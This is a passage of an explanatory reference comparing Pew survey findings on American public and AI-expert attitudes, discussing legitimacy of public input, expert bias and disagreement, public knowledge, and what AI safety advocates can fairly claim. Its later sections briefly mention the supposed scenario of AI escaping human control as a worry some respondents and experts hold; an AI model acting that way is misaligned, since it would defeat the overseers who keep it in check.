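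Pew heard from more than 16 times as many people, and it chose them at random, so its survey is a much better guide to what Americans think. But answering a survey is a weak form of participation. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, place opinion surveys at "consultation", the fourth of eight rungs on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. They consider consultation a legitimate step but not enough on its own. Pew's respondents could not choose the questions or discuss them with each other, and no official had to act on the answers.

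Pew's figures don't show that people are asking for a voice in national AI policy. The 55% of adults who wanted more control were answering a question about AI in their own lives. Some may want a voice in policy, but others may only want to be able to switch off a feature on their phone.

### A collision between companies and the public

Wiblin's version is more a prediction than a moral argument. He told Yam that many people at the leading AI companies expect AI to start improving itself within about five years, and also to replace most office workers and make many decisions for people. If this began to happen, he said, it would "push so many buttons for the public". People might get used to it, but they might also feel they were losing control and try to stop it.

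One of Pew's results fits this prediction well. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 63% of adults said AI would never reach the point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, and 13% said it would. About half of the experts expected to trust it one day. Other results count against the prediction. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of adults were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks, and 70% saw a role for it in searching for financial crimes. The public seems to object to some uses of AI far more than to others, so a collision would depend on which of their plans the companies carry out.

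Yam would not predict whether the public's unease would turn into a "techlash" or prove to be "a nothing burger". She saw warning signs in people's wish for more control and their low confidence in government and industry. But she did not come away from the research thinking it was "all doom and gloom", and she thought that successes in medicine or fraud detection could improve AI's reputation. Wiblin was less cautious in his written introduction to the episode, where he wrote that the "impending 'techlash'" might be "more severe than industry anticipates". That is his own reading of the data, not a conclusion drawn by Yam or Pew.

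Her own case for listening to the public is narrower and doesn't imply that the public should have the final word. Most of the debate about AI takes place among insiders, she said, while about half of American adults have no college degree. She described polling as "bringing the voice of regular people into a conversation" that is still mostly elite. Policymakers need to know what worries their constituents, and companies need to know how people receive their products.

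The prediction of a backlash and the legitimacy argument can also each be true without the other. People might put up with decisions they had no part in, so the absence of a backlash wouldn't show that the public consented. They might also rebel against a policy that their elected representatives had properly approved.

### The experts' stake in AI

Wiblin suggested that pessimists might stay out of the field. He also mentioned the very high salaries that some experts earn, and contrasted their experience with that of an office worker who believes AI has taken their job.

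Having a stake in AI might bias the experts' judgement, but it might also make their answers correct, because Pew asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. An engineer who expects AI to raise her pay and a clerk who expects to lose his job to it could both be right. The 52-point gap on personal benefit would then reflect different prospects rather than a disagreement about AI. This helps the legitimacy argument, which requires the two groups to have different interests but holds even if neither is mistaken.

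Bias matters more for questions about the whole country. Experts at companies were only 8 points more positive than those at universities about AI's impact on the United States, and the university experts were 38 points more positive than the public. Employment in industry therefore explains little of the gap, but the comparison doesn't rule out bias, because academics also have careers and research grants at stake.

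Leaving the decisions to experts would also mean choosing which experts, because they disagree. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 58% of men but only 30% of women thought they would one day trust AI with important decisions. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Prominent researchers also hold "dramatically different views" on how dangerous building such a system would be, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

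Many researchers seem to accept some form of the argument's conclusion. Most of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. But when asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 0.1% mentioned the public's lack of involvement in governing it, while 5% mentioned the public's poor understanding of it.

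### How much the public knows

Wiblin began the interview by noting that a critic of relying on public opinion might say it is too early to ask, because many people have not thought much about AI or used it extensively. Several of Pew's results support this. A third of the public could not say whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. In 2024, only a third of the public had ever used a chatbot, compared with 98% of experts.

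Critics could also cite Pew's finding that 79% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did so themselves. But Pew did not measure actual use, so the public may be overlooking AI, or the experts may be misjudging the public.

Yam had three replies to the objection:

- **People can say that they don't know.** Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, so people with no opinion don't have to invent one. Yam compared the 33% who were unsure about benefit or harm to undecided voters, whose views could change as events unfold.
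- **The questions are about broad attitudes.** Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and gives people a one-sentence definition of AI. Someone can have a view on whether AI will be good for their work without knowing how it functions.
- **Pew repeats its questions.** Yam accepts that opinion may move quickly, and gives this as a reason to keep measuring it. Wiblin recalled that Americans were fairly positive about nuclear power until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yam said that AI might have a similar disaster or a success like the moon landing.

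The comparison with undecided voters is useful, but unsure adults don't account for the whole gap between the public and experts. If every unsure adult had decided that AI would benefit them, the public's figure would have risen from 24% to 57%, still 19 points below the experts'. Pew's newer figures can't show whether these adults have since made up their minds. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found only 19% unsure about AI's effect on them personally, but that survey let people answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did.

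The share of the public more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved in Pew Research Center surveys since 2023, so "unsettled" is also a poor description of the public's overall mood. People became more familiar with the technology over much of that time. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% who had ever used one in 2024, although Pew had changed the question. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of their worry, concern should have started to fall.

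Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of them expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Education makes a small difference. Yam said that 43% of people with postgraduate degrees were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 54% of those with a high school education or less. Even among postgraduates, the share was nearly three times the 15% Pew found among experts in 2024.

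The claim that the public would agree with the experts if it knew more about AI has little support in Pew's data so far. O'Donovan and colleagues say that scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. But Pew's data don't prove that learning about AI leaves people's views unchanged, because Pew has not published results that follow the same people as they begin to use it. Wiblin told Yam that he would like to see such results.

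### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

Pew asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years, so nobody can check the answers properly until 2044. Even then, people might disagree about the result, because calling an impact "positive" involves a value judgement as well as a forecast. Yam said that someone can believe AI will help to solve problems and still dislike handing those problems over to a computer. Two people could make the same forecast about AI in schools and disagree about whether the change would be progress or a loss. Technical expertise may help with the forecast, but it gives no special authority over the value judgement.

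Expertise may not help much with forecasting either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, warns that surveys of researchers may attract too many people who are optimistic about their field. It also says that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so it is hard to know how much to trust their forecasts.

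O'Donovan and colleagues object to how some surveys use researchers. They mainly criticize a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They say the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions hid how uncertain and divided the researchers were.

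They do not make this charge against Pew, and it only partly applies. Pew did ask for predictions, including whether AI would cause major harm or make people more productive. But it asked for broad answers rather than dates or numerical probabilities, and it let people say they were unsure. It also asked the public the same questions and presents the results as a comparison of two groups' views. Anyone who treats the experts' answers as correct and the public's different answers as mistakes is adding their own assumption. The worry that optimists were more likely to respond does apply to Pew's sample, as does the lack of a track record.

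The legitimacy argument doesn't depend on the public being right, because people have an interest in decisions that affect their work and their children's education even if their fears turn out to be exaggerated. But it doesn't justify letting public predictions overrule technical evidence. "Not alone" is compatible with many arrangements, including a Congress that takes expert advice and then votes, and Pew's figures do not support one of them over another.

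### What AI safety advocates can claim

Campaigners against catastrophic risks from AI are most tempted to cite Pew Research Center's finding on major harm to humans. Pew found that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was likely to cause such harm, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought this unlikely.

This gap is awkward for advocates who appeal to expert authority. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and campaigners often cite such warnings. Yet 46% of the experts who responded to Pew thought major harm unlikely, while one in five thought it likely, and the public was more worried than the experts. An advocate can fairly report the one in five, which is a lot for people who work on the technology, but it would be misleading to leave out the 46%.

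The two groups may also have had different harms in mind. Wiblin suggested that experts probably think of AI escaping human control or of catastrophic misuse, while the public may think of lost jobs and weaker relationships. Yam said that Wiblin might be right and that this could explain part of the gap. The 35% could therefore include many people whose main worry is that children will stop thinking for themselves, so it should not be read as the share of Americans who fear a catastrophe.

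A later survey gives a better idea of what people fear. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025. In that survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them an open-ended question about their main reason. The table gives the most common themes from Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* and the job-loss figure that Wiblin quoted in the interview. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

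| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% | about 15% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% | about 10% |
| Loss of control over AI | 17% | about 10% |
| Use for crime or other bad purposes | 11% | about 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | about 5% |

So about one American in ten volunteered loss of control as the main reason for seeing high risks. Even people in this group had different worries. One man wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", a complaint about government. Another person wrote that AI had "already surpassed human intellect", in an answer that one of Yam's colleagues labelled a Terminator scenario. Only the second is close to what safety researchers usually mean by losing control. Yam was struck by how many people mentioned *The Terminator*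 or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and suggested that films had prepared the public to fear AI long before chatbots existed.

The figures don't show that the other 90% are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Pew asked for only one main reason, and it didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium for a reason. The same caution applies to a number that critics of the safety movement use. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster, as their greatest worry, and they present this as a corrective to the movement's focus on long-term dangers. But no single worry in their survey reached 11%, and another 4% named keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. A researcher could consider extinction a serious possibility and still worry more about misinformation.

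Advocates of slower development have a more direct result to cite. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The question did not cover why people felt this way or whether they would support a law to slow AI down. Pew asked only the public, so there is no expert figure for comparison.
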